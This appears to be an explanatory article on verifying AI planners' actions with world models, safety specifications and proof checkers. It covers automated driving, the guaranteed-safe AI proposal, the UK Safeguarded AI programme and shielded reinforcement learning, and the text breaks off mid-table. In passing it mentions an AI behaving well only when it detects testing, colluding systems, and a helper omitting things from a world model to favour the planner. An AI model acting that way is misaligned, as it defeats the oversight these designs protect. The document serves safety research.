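# Checking an AI agent's actions against a world model instead of inspecting its planner

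## How a gatekeeper for an AI planner works

A gatekeeper sits between a planner, the AI system that proposes actions, and the machinery that carries them out. It contains a world model, which explicitly describes what each action may lead to, and a safety specification, which states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. It lets an action through only if the world model predicts that the specification will hold. The planner may be a neural network, a language model or a conventional search program, and checking a proposal does not require knowing how the planner arrived at it. Engineers have built gatekeepers of this kind for automated cars, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed the same separation of planning and checking for AI systems with much greater reach.

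The more familiar way to gain confidence in a planner is to look inside it, but large neural networks are hard to read. A gate is appealing because the consequences of a single action can be fairly easy to work out in a setting that people have described well. Whether a gate lets people do without understanding the planner depends on exactly what it guarantees, which is quickest to see by following one action through it.

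### One proposal on the road

Automated driving is a concrete example. In the *SanDRA* design (2025), a large language model proposes driving decisions and a separate program checks them by reachability analysis. The program computes the positions and speeds that the car could reach and compares them with the space that other road users could occupy.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind another car at the same speed, and the planner proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second. The world model allows the driver in front to do anything from holding a steady speed to braking at 8 m/s², and it assigns no probabilities to these possibilities. This kind of uncertainty is called nondeterminism, and the check has to cover every possibility. If the model includes everything that can really happen, and possibly some things that can't, it is a sound over-approximation.

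The specification here is that the two cars never touch. The verifier, the procedure that establishes whether an action meets the specification in the world model, checks the worst case, in which the front car brakes at once. The front car stops after 25 metres, so its rear bumper is then 55 metres from where the automated car began. The automated car covers 21 metres while it accelerates to 22 metres per second, and needs another 30.25 metres to brake to a halt at 8 m/s². That makes 51.25 metres, with 3.75 metres to spare, so the gate passes the proposal. If the gap had been 24 metres at the start, the cars would have collided in the model and the gate would have refused the proposal.

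If a gate refuses a proposal while the car is moving at 72 km/h, something still has to control the car. The gate therefore needs a backup controller, a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the planner's proposal fails. For the same reason, the calculation covered the emergency braking as well as the acceleration. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), the planner must find, at each step, a trajectory that leaves a fail-safe manoeuvre available at the next step. If a proposal fails, the system first shifts the intended acceleration gradually towards the fail-safe manoeuvre until some version passes. If none does, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory that it verified one step earlier. By induction, the car always has a verified way to reach a safe state, because it sets off with one and every approved action ends somewhere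 that offers another.

This caution can rule out useful manoeuvres. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) points out that other drivers can combine their manoeuvres in infinitely many ways, and that a car that had to stay clear of all of them could never overtake. A gentle backup also makes the gate refuse more proposals. If the emergency braking in the example were a comfortable 4 m/s², the car would need 81.5 metres to stop, and the gate would refuse the same proposal at any gap under 56.5 metres.

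Designers therefore use assumptions to narrow the set of possibilities. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, aim for what they call legal safety, meaning that the automated vehicle never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. Their verifier takes only the intended trajectory as input, so it can serve as a safety layer for existing planners. According to *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the Technical University of Munich's account of the work, the verifier works with all standard motion control programs and did not reduce driving performance in simulations.

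### Certificates

The verifier's arithmetic was easy in this example. For an electricity grid or a large piece of software, somebody has to find a proof that the specification holds, which may be far too hard for a small trusted program. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a British research programme, Dalrymple (2024) proposes having opaque AI systems search for the proof and trusting only the check of the result. The AI must supply its answer with a certificate, which is evidence that a very simple program can use to confirm the answer. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but given the certificate "83 times 97", a program can confirm the answer with one multiplication, regardless of who found the factors or why.

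The emergency trajectory on the road serves much the same purpose. Many manoeuvres might stop the car safely, and choosing a good one can take a sophisticated program, but the verifier only has to check that the proposed manoeuvre stays out of the space that other road users might occupy.

### Checking an output or proving a policy

So far the gate has checked one action in one situation, such as a particular acceleration at a particular gap. A more ambitious aim is to prove that the planner's whole policy, the rule that assigns an action to every history of observations it might face, will choose a safe action in any situation. Engineers can prove this before the planner runs.

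Work on cars has mostly relied on checks made during the drive, which have to cover only the current situation. Pek, Koschi and Althoff note in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that no two traffic situations are alike, and that even after grouping similar ones, there would be too many to verify in practice. TUM's *Formal Methods for Active Trajectory Verification*, a project with the Ford Motor Company, adds that nobody knows the car's surroundings before launch.

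An output check must finish before the action is due, and it is of little use without a backup. A policy proof has no such deadline, but it covers only one planner, and the property must be proved again if the network is retrained. The output check can be used unchanged with the next planner. Dalrymple allows for both, and suggests that even a network with a proof should run alongside a runtime monitor, which checks during operation that observations still agree with the world model. For example, if the car in front brakes at 10 m/s², the assumed limit of 8 is wrong, and any proof that relied on it no longer holds.

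A policy proof does look inside the planner in one sense, since a proof about a neural network has to use the network's weights. But it treats them as a large mathematical function, so nobody has to learn why the planner prefers one action to another, which is what people usually want from inspection.

### What inspecting the planner would mean

Planner legibility is how well people can tell, from the planner itself, why it proposes what it does. Researchers can analyse a network's internal computations, for instance by finding a pattern of activity that tracks the distance to the car in front and then testing whether the decision changes when they alter that pattern. With a language model, they can read the reasoning it writes before it answers. This takes no special tools, but the text may not reflect the computation behind the decision. Engineers can also build the planner from readable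 parts, such as explicit rules or short programs, which leaves much less to decipher afterwards.

Any of these might reveal that the planner proposed to accelerate because it mistook the brake lights ahead for reflections. The gate would pass the proposal at 30 metres and refuse it at 24, without detecting the mistake in either case.

### The guarantee and its four conditions

What the gate provides in exchange is a conditional statement. No unacceptable outcome will follow from an approved action, provided that:

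1. the world model covers everything that can happen after the action;
2. the specification covers everything that matters, so that it forbids every outcome that would count as harm;
3. the verifier is sound, so that it never approves an action that breaks the specification in the model;
4. the system carries out the approved action and nothing else.

Let R be the set of outcomes that can really follow the action, and M the set that the model allows. Model coverage means that R lies inside M. Let H be the set of harmful outcomes, and F the set of forbidden ones. Specification coverage means that H lies inside F. A sound verifier approves an action only when M and F share no members. A harmful outcome that could really follow an approved action would belong to both R and H, and therefore to both M and F, so no such outcome exists. The argument also depends on faithful execution, because R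 describes what can really happen only if the machine performs the action that was checked. If the specification tolerates a small probability of a forbidden outcome, the same argument bounds the real probability, as long as the true probabilities are among those that the model allows.

Each condition can fail by itself. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the automated car needs 51.25 metres to stop and has little more than 30. This is a model gap, because the model left out the possibility of such a sudden stop. There is also a specification gap in the example, because the specification covers only contact between cars and so allows a stop violent enough to injure a passenger. A rounding error in the stopping distance could make the verifier unsound. A cruise control with a separate connection to the throttle could override an action that the gate had approved.

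None of the four conditions depends on the planner's reasons. The stopping distance is 51.25 metres whether the planner is careful, confused about the road or trying to cause a collision. As far as the logic goes, this is a good argument for leaving the planner opaque, but it doesn't remove the need for trust. Ammann observes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 revision of Dalrymple's thesis, that as proof search and verification grow in scale, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and that people have to audit these with particular care.

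### Why search strains the model and the specification

The planner still affects whether the conditions hold. The conditions don't refer to its reasons, but its choices determine which parts of the world model the system visits.

Suppose the road is wet and the automated car's worn tyres let it brake at only 7 m/s², while the model still assumes 8. The car then needs about 55.6 metres to stop after its burst of acceleration. The gate continues to approve the burst at any gap of 26.25 metres or more, but the real minimum is now about 30.6, so it approves dangerous bursts across a range of just over four metres. A planner that picked its gap at random between 26.25 and 100 metres would land in that range about one time in seventeen. A planner that searches for the best plan the gate will approve, scoring plans by how closely the car keeps up with the traffic, chooses 26.25 metres almost every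 time. This can happen without any malicious aim or information about the tyres, because the score favours plans at the limit of what the gate permits, which is where the model's errors matter.

Specification gaps have a similar effect. If harmful plans that nobody thought to forbid also happen to score well, a planner that searches for high scores will find them far more often than one that picks plans at random. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is that the winning plan scored highest because of an error. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the score, however, a searching planner is no more likely than a random one to choose a plan affected by them.

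The gate can also be part of the planner's training. Dalrymple lists a technique called probabilistic shielding, in which training skips actions that the verifier would reject. This makes training more efficient, but the planner can still try a harmful plan that the verifier wrongly accepts, and if that plan scores well, training reinforces it. A search could also find any faults in the verifier or the link to the machinery, but engineers build both and can test them or prove them correct in isolation. The world model has to match the world and the specification has to match what people care about, and a proof alone can't establish either match.

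### Drexler's open agency model

The idea that different parties should propose and check plans comes partly from the open agency model, which Eric Drexler, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, put forward in 2023. Earlier writing on AI risk often imagined a single agent that both plans and acts, with internal goals and plans that might be secret. Drexler proposed dividing the work. Generative models produce many plans on request, most of which are discarded. Independent critics help people compare the rest and choose among them. Other systems carry out the chosen steps under budgets and schedules, while separate monitoring guides revisions.

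Drexler added that the model describes "roles and relationships, not the systems that fill those roles", so a very capable AI could occupy any role, or all of them. The plans stay open to scrutiny because they have to pass from one role to another. A plan must be a document that other components can act on, "not Transformer activations" (the internal signals of a language model), and a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Drexler therefore asks for readable plans but doesn't ask for the planner's internals to be inspected. He had large undertakings in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and thought single agents were efficient and unproblematic for driving a car.

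His critics are general evaluators that use neither a formal world model nor proofs. This leaves them more open to an objection that a reader raised in a comment on *The Open Agency Model*, that nothing rules out collusion between the AI systems in the various roles. The objection has little force against a gate whose last step is a small proof checker, because a planner can't collude with a program that has no goals. It has more force one stage earlier, where Dalrymple wants AI systems to help write the world model and the specification. A system related to the planner could leave something out to help it, and the proof checker would still confirm the result. Dalrymple's answer is that teams of humans must audit the models, which must therefore be written in a language that people can read.

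## The guaranteed-safe AI proposal and the UK programme built on it

Dalrymple's answer requires a lot of the world model, because people have to be able to read it and it also has to cover what really happens. The main dispute about guaranteed safe AI is whether anyone can build such models for AI systems with a wide reach. Dalrymple published the proposal in 2024 with sixteen co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They use the name for a family of research programmes that all rely on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, an arrangement they trace back to a problem-solving program published in 1961.

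Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case for guaranteed-safe AI with the limits of testing. Testers can find dangerous behaviour, but failing to find any doesn't show that there is none. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day. Testing also relies on the conditions of use resembling those of the test, and an AI system could defeat it by behaving well only when it detects that it is being tested. Above some level of risk, Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to be responsible for showing that a system is safe, as the makers of aircraft and medical devices already are.

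### What counts as a guarantee

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that meets three criteria. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier establishes, with a proof or a numerical bound, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The world model covers all future effects of the system and its surroundings that are relevant to the specification, and where feasible it errs towards including too much.

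The guaranteed-safe AI proposal requires a world model, unlike much of the earlier work on proofs about neural networks, which usually concerns inputs and outputs. Such a proof might establish that a slight change to a photograph never changes the label a network gives it. But if the output is a dose of medicine, whether it does harm depends on the patient, so the verifier needs a model of the patient to prove anything about harm.

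Each of the three parts can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues grade them by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The same number in two columns of this table doesn't mean the same rigour.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the code | None | No quantitative guarantee |
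| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Tests with randomly varied details |
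| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Formal logic in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
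| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | | | An upper limit that the true probability of failure can't exceed |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Engineers can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling its sensors very rigorously and the people around it much more loosely. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. Suppose a verifier is testing a braking controller at different speeds and distances. At level 7 it would eventually reach every combination, but if someone stopped it after an hour, nobody would know how much it had missed. At level 8 engineers would know how much it had missed. Level 9 gives them an upper bound on the probability of failure,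 and a complete proof makes that bound zero within the model.

The threshold is less firm than it looks, because the definition also allows asymptotic guarantees, which become exact only with unlimited computation. In his thesis for the British programme, Dalrymple accepted level 7, provided that the method actively searches for the worst case. That might be good enough for a study that can run for months, but it is much less useful for a gate that must return a result within a second.

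For the other two scales, diagrams in the 2024 paper sort existing research programmes by whether they qualify, might qualify or don't qualify. Dalrymple's own programme aimed at world models between levels 2 and 4.

### Reading the model instead of the AI

Dalrymple and colleagues state that the guarantee holds "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable", and regardless of how developers produced the AI. None of the three criteria in their definition refers to the AI's reasons for acting. Some of the verifiers in the table use the network's internal states, but only to find failures faster.

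With this approach, people need to understand the world model instead of the planner. Ideally the world model is interpretable, since all trust in the approach depends on it. But some specifications still require understanding the planner. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so this specification requires an extremely detailed world model. The developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from the network. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this is difficult when the network is a black box. A rule against lying raises a similar problem. The planner can go uninspected only if the specification is about outcomes in the world and the world model can predict them.

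An alternative is to use automated tools to extract a human-readable policy from the planner's network, and then prove guarantees about that policy directly. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this may be easier where nobody can build a good enough world model. They suspect that it will often be harder, because a good policy may be more complicated than the world it operates in. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well, and the axioms of Euclidean geometry are easier to write down than a program that is good at proving theorems from them.

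Chess makes the argument look stronger than it is, though. Its rules are true by definition, whereas a model of a hospital can be wrong. Verification can also be hard even when the rules are simple. It is easy to check whether a move is legal, but whether it loses the game depends on all the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on, and nobody has worked this out for the opening position. Safety specifications tend to resemble the second problem, since they concern what an action leads to.

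In other cases, the policy is simpler than the world model. A thermostat's policy fits in a sentence, but an accurate model of how air moves through the building would take a great deal of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call it an empirical question whether the world model or the policy is easier to make interpretable in a given domain.

People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, because such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose describing human behaviour with nondeterminism, which gives up accuracy about people but keeps the model sound.

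### How a vague model can support a guarantee

Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a village's water tank. The tank contains 600 litres, and the specification limits it to 950 at all times. The planner proposes to run the pump for ten minutes, and the pump delivers between 30 and 32 litres a minute. Nobody can predict when the villagers will use water, so the world model includes every possible total draw from 0 to 20 litres a minute.

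After ten minutes the tank holds at least 600 + 300 − 200 = 700 litres and at most 600 + 320 − 0 = 920. Every possible level is below 950, so the gate approves the plan. The model leaves out the villagers' habits and allows for things that may never happen, such as nobody using a tap at seven in the morning. This makes the model an over-approximation but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

An engineer could make the model more precise by using past records, which might put demand at 12 litres a minute. With the pump delivering 31 litres a minute, the model would predict 790 litres in the tank after ten minutes, which is probably close to the truth on most days. A gate using this model would also approve a 14-minute run, because the predicted level would be 866 litres. On a day when the whole village is away at a wedding, the same run could take the tank to 1,048 litres.

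The sound model also makes the gate block runs that would usually be safe. For example, the gate blocks a 12-minute run because the worst case is 984 litres, although the tank would end up at about 828 litres on an ordinary day. If the engineers kept widening the ranges to be on the safe side, the gate would eventually block nearly everything.

Such a model can include probabilities. Suppose that in one run out of a thousand, the switch jams and the pump keeps going for another ten minutes. If nobody is drawing water, the tank passes its limit. If the villagers are drawing 20 litres a minute, it reaches 840 litres at most and stays within the limit. So the probability of breaking the specification is 1 in 1,000 on the quietest day and zero on the busiest. The engineers don't have to say how likely a quiet day is, because the verifier uses the worse figure.

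In general, let B be the set of behaviours that the model allows the villagers. For a proposed action *a* and a tolerated risk *p*, the gate requires that

P_b(harm | *a*) ≤ *p* for every *b* in B.

If the villagers' real behaviour is in B and the model is right about the switch, the real risk is at most *p*.

Soundness also lets engineers replace a detailed model with a coarse one. A detailed model of the tank would include every current in the water, while a coarse one would include only the volume. The coarse model is a sound abstraction if, whatever detailed state the tank starts in, it never rules out a volume that the detailed model could produce. Level 4 of the world-model scale requires a proof that the world model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physics.

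### Can anyone build an adequate world model?

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that for the most serious threats from advanced AI, nobody can represent the relevant parts of the world in such a system. His example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but this did not prove that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer would not short-circuit. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, programming failures make up about 20% of the risk to Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

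Dickson mainly criticizes an example from the 2024 paper in which an AI system checks requests for synthetic DNA and approves a sequence only if its risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. He argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect someone is to simulate the virus and the entire body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, and the researchers had chosen an unusually simple cell to make this possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state, and scientists at Google took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson concludes that people can expect guarantees only about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

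Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, makes a related complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one part of safety research. But he thinks a world model just moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent that time asking directly what they are afraid of and why it would or wouldn't happen.

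Hatfield-Dodds also observes that reality is both complicated and partly unknown. The objection about the unknown seems to me harder to answer, since nondeterminism deals well with complication.

A range can cover a quantity that engineers know about but can't predict, such as water demand, but not a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection and give three replies. First, a world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy, so the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. For example, if the chance of error at each step has a known limit, the final figure takes that limit into account. Second, they argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that carries out complicated plans reliably, which it could do only in a world predictable enough to model. Third, every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the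 world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The second reply is weaker than it sounds. An attacker needs only one plan with predictable effects, while the verifier has to cover everything that might follow from every plan it approves. An AI system's predictions might also be accurate but in a form that people can't audit. The gate's one advantage is that it can refuse whatever it can't model, but the people it protects this way lose the benefits of the refused plans. The third reply is true, but it doesn't settle Hatfield-Dodds's question about where the effort is best spent.

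Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, has answered the DNA example in more detail. She argues that a guarantee requires an accurate model, meaning one that never excludes the truth, but that such a model can be quite inexact. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This requires modelling a tiny patch of cell membrane, rather than a whole body or the course of an illness. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, which is the same kind of drawback as refusing the 12-minute run of the pump.

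Her proposal makes the task far smaller, but she acknowledges that it is still beyond current science. It also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which someone uses gene-editing tools to insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a much more modest goal, a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. This would require a list of those pathogens and a reliable way to match sequences against it, and it wouldn't protect against a pathogen that isn't on the list.

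Ammann also limits the scope of the approach. She thinks it suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but doubts it can produce safe chatbots or handle problems that depend on what individual people do. She is fairly close to the critics on what is feasible, but disagrees with them about how much those fields matter. She expects many narrow applications to have a significant combined effect, especially by protecting infrastructure from attack, whereas Dickson thinks the gravest threats lie outside those fields.

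The 2024 paper's examples are more ambitious, ranging from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. One is a household robot that must ensure that no harm comes to people. The world model sketched for that robot covers the layouts of homes, the household tasks and the robot's own constraints, but not people.

### The gatekeeper in ARIA's first thesis

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, put the idea into practice with its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple's direction. He looked for applications that would be easier to model. They had to rest on settled science and good measurements, and small errors in the starting conditions couldn't make the predictions useless. Ideally, they would be difficult only because they had many interacting parts. Candidates included balancing an electricity grid and planning clinical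 trials. Dalrymple wanted the programme to produce an AI system that performed better than existing operations in at least one narrow domain and was more robust.

The gatekeeper in this plan consists largely of AI. Its three components all start from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day:

1. One component helps experts to write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and to state the specification in the model's terms.
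2. Another searches for proofs that the probability of harm stays below a limit. It supplies certificates, which go to a proof checker that engineers have formally verified.
3. The last is a training process that turns a frontier model into the network that will do the job. The second component then tries to prove that this network meets the specification. When the attempt turns up a situation in which the network fails, the trainers can add it to the training data.

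Dalrymple gives the example of a specification that limits the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Under this specification, a grid controller wouldn't be at fault for storm damage. It could also do nothing during an accident it could have prevented, because its actions are judged against what would have happened if it had done nothing.

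The plan includes a backup policy that does the job less well than the main one but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. Both sets of guarantees last for a limited time. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that a shorter period leaves less to prove, and that the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode if nobody has verified it again by the end of the period. Ammann has pointed to a design with even fewer requirements for the main controller, in which the verifier only checks that the backup could still recover the situation.

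The third component means that Dalrymple intended to change the planner itself. He wanted a network "with high verifiability" and listed several ways to get one, including pruning, which removes connections from a network, and distillation, which trains a new network, often a smaller one, to imitate the original. Such changes might be necessary because, according to Hatfield-Dodds's talk, even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal verification tools to handle usefully.

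The plan required control over how engineers built the planner, but it didn't require the planner to be legible, since a network can be easier to verify without being easier to read. A gate that only checks outputs doesn't need that control. Dalrymple kept output checks as an option for cases where a proof about the whole policy would take too much computation.

He also had to explain why anyone would accept such restrictions while competitors used AI freely. In his analysis, countries and companies might agree to use superhuman AI only inside verified systems if the research took less than 15 years and the verified systems meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. Under those conditions, and some further modelling assumptions, no party would gain by breaking the agreement alone. The programme's demonstrations were meant to persuade people that both conditions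 could be met.

### The programme changes course

In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning work. Dalrymple explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the skills the team was meant to develop would soon appear in ordinary models anyway. He had already concluded that he would probably choose none of the applicants.

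ARIA dropped its plan to have a dedicated team train networks for verifiability and instead put the money into the toolkit, the open-source software that people and AI systems use to write models, state specifications and check proofs. Ammann, who has since become the programme's director, puts the sum at £18 million in her 2026 revision of Dalrymple's thesis. The toolkit still has to support proofs about neural controllers, but the AI systems that use it to write programs and search for proofs will mostly be ones that other developers release.

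Ammann also writes that a timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. Dalrymple's 15-year and 5% thresholds were meant to achieve that consensus. She proposes making society more resilient instead, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use instead of dedicated wires.

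This choice makes the world model easier to write, because a program's behavior depends mostly on its code and inputs, which engineers can describe. It also changes when checking is needed. A grid controller would keep proposing actions for as long as it ran, so either those actions would have to be checked or the policy behind them verified. A firewall needs a proof only once, before it is installed, and the AI system that wrote the firewall is not involved after that. The system's reasoning can affect the outcome only through the code, the specification and the assumptions in the proof.

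Ammann notes that trust now rests on the specifications and assumptions, so ARIA is funding tools to reveal hidden assumptions and awkward edge cases. She also shares a concern raised by Dickson, who asked how the buyer of a DNA synthesiser could know that their machine is the one the proof describes, when a hidden flaw in the circuits would be enough to make it a different machine. Ammann agrees that anyone relying on someone else's proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system in question, and she treats this as work still to be done. For scientific models of subjects such as climate and epidemics, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. That would be considerably weaker than a safety guarantee, because a consistent model can still be wrong about the world.

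In May 2026 the toolkit was fully funded, some of the money for applications was still unallocated, and the programme was due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann lists several open questions, including how much AI agents can speed up formal verification. She says this still depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are. ARIA therefore continues to monitor whether alignment methods keep working as AI systems become more capable, and whether it is safe to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

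## Shields for reinforcement-learning agents

Probabilistic shielding, one of the training techniques on Dalrymple's list, comes from research on reinforcement learning. A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually settles on a policy that earns as much reward as possible. It often acts at random while learning, so a robot trained this way may hit many walls before it learns to avoid them. Here the learning agent is the planner, and a shield withholds dangerous actions from it both during and after training.

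In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed a strict version of shielding, in which the agent must never violate the specification. Engineers write the specification and a coarse world model, called an abstraction in the paper. Before the agent takes its first action, a program works out which actions to permit in every situation the model allows.

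### A game solved in advance

The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its operators include G, which means "at every step from now on", and X, which means "at the next step". In one of the paper's examples, a 100-litre hot-water tank must never run dry or overflow, which is written as G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100). Another rule protects the valve by requiring it to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

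The method works for safety properties. A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "The tank will eventually be full" is not a safety property, because however long the tank has stayed half empty, it might still fill up later.

In the abstraction, between 1 and 2 litres flow into the tank each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. It gives no probabilities within these ranges. It also leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn to keep low but which doesn't affect whether the tank overflows.

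The program combines the abstraction and the specification into a two-player game. On each turn, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and then the system picks an action. The system loses if the specification ever fails. The game for the water tank has 602 states. To solve it, the program starts with all the states in which the specification has not yet failed. It removes any state where the environment has a move that leaves the system no way to reach a remaining state, and repeats this until no more states can be removed. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the system can stay safe forever.

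Working backwards like this reveals danger well before the tank reaches an unsafe level. A level of 94 litres is safe, but opening the valve at that point commits the tank to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres a second. If nobody draws water during that time, the level could reach the 100-litre limit, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. When the tank is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain before a closed valve may open again.

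The result is a table that lists, for each state of the game and each observation, the actions that lead back into the winning region. The shield can give the agent this list before the agent chooses, or it can wait for the agent's choice and replace any action that isn't on the list. In the second arrangement, the agent may also rank several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

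### Why the guarantee holds for any learner

The run starts in the winning region. Whatever the environment does, every state there has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads to a state in the region. By induction, the run never leaves the region, so it never violates the specification. This argument has the same form as the one for the automated car that always keeps a verified way to stop. It doesn't depend on the agent, so it holds even if the agent is a half-trained neural network, a random number generator or a program designed to make the tank overflow.

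Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks actions only when necessary. For every blocked action, some environment consistent with the abstraction and all observations so far could produce a violation after that action, whatever the agent did next.

Both proofs assume that the abstraction covers everything the environment can do. If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won from then on, and the table permits every action. This is mathematically reasonable because the guarantee only covers environments that fit the model. In a real plant, however, the shield would stop protecting anything as soon as the environment departed from the model, unless a separate monitor raised an alarm.

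The guarantee also applies only to the agent and the shield together. When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the designers can penalise the agent for proposing it or let the agent keep the reward earned by the replacement. If the agent keeps the reward, training does not discourage it from proposing unsafe actions. Even with penalties, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

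### Experiments with strict shields

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four tasks. In the first, a robot had to visit coloured regions of a small grid in a set order without hitting walls or, in one version, staying on a bomb for more than two steps. Computing the shield took two seconds. Only the unshielded agents received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster, partly because they learned about at least two actions from each correction. An unshielded agent trained with large penalties for unsafe actions, a common alternative to a shield, never reached the best reward. On a larger grid with a moving opponent, the only agent to find the best path was a shielded one that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections.

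In the second task, a neural network learned to drive a simulated car around a block. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank task, all the agents found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

The remaining task was *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing without any divers while it had plenty of oxygen. With the shield, the agent never broke these rules and performed about as well as it did without it. The shield didn't protect the submarine from the other dangers in the water because the rules didn't cover them.

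These experiments are better evidence about learning than about safety in the real world. The grid abstractions were exact, and in *Seaquest* the shield read the oxygen level from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. Alshiekh and colleagues say the method's main downside is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe.

### Shields that accept some risk

A strict shield blocks every action that has any chance of leading to harm. Among moving forklifts, it could block nearly every action. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore use a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. A verifier computes each action's risk, which is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible.

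The shield permits an action *a* if

δ × risk(*a*) ≤ risk(safest action),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 it permits only the safest action, and at δ = 0 it permits everything. At δ = 0.04 it permits actions up to 25 times as risky as the safest one. Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed limit would leave the agent with nothing it could do.

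They tried this on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They modelled the ghosts by counting how often the ghosts moved in each direction in small mazes, depending on roughly where the player was. The model is therefore an estimate and may not cover everything a ghost might do. A full model of one maze would have about 10⁵⁰ states, but leaving out the dots, which don't affect safety, reduced this to about 10¹². The verifier checked only ten steps ahead, which kept the computation manageable and limited the build-up of modelling errors.

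Jansen and colleagues trained each agent for 300 games. An agent gained 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point for each step and 500 for being caught.

| Maze | Ghosts | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
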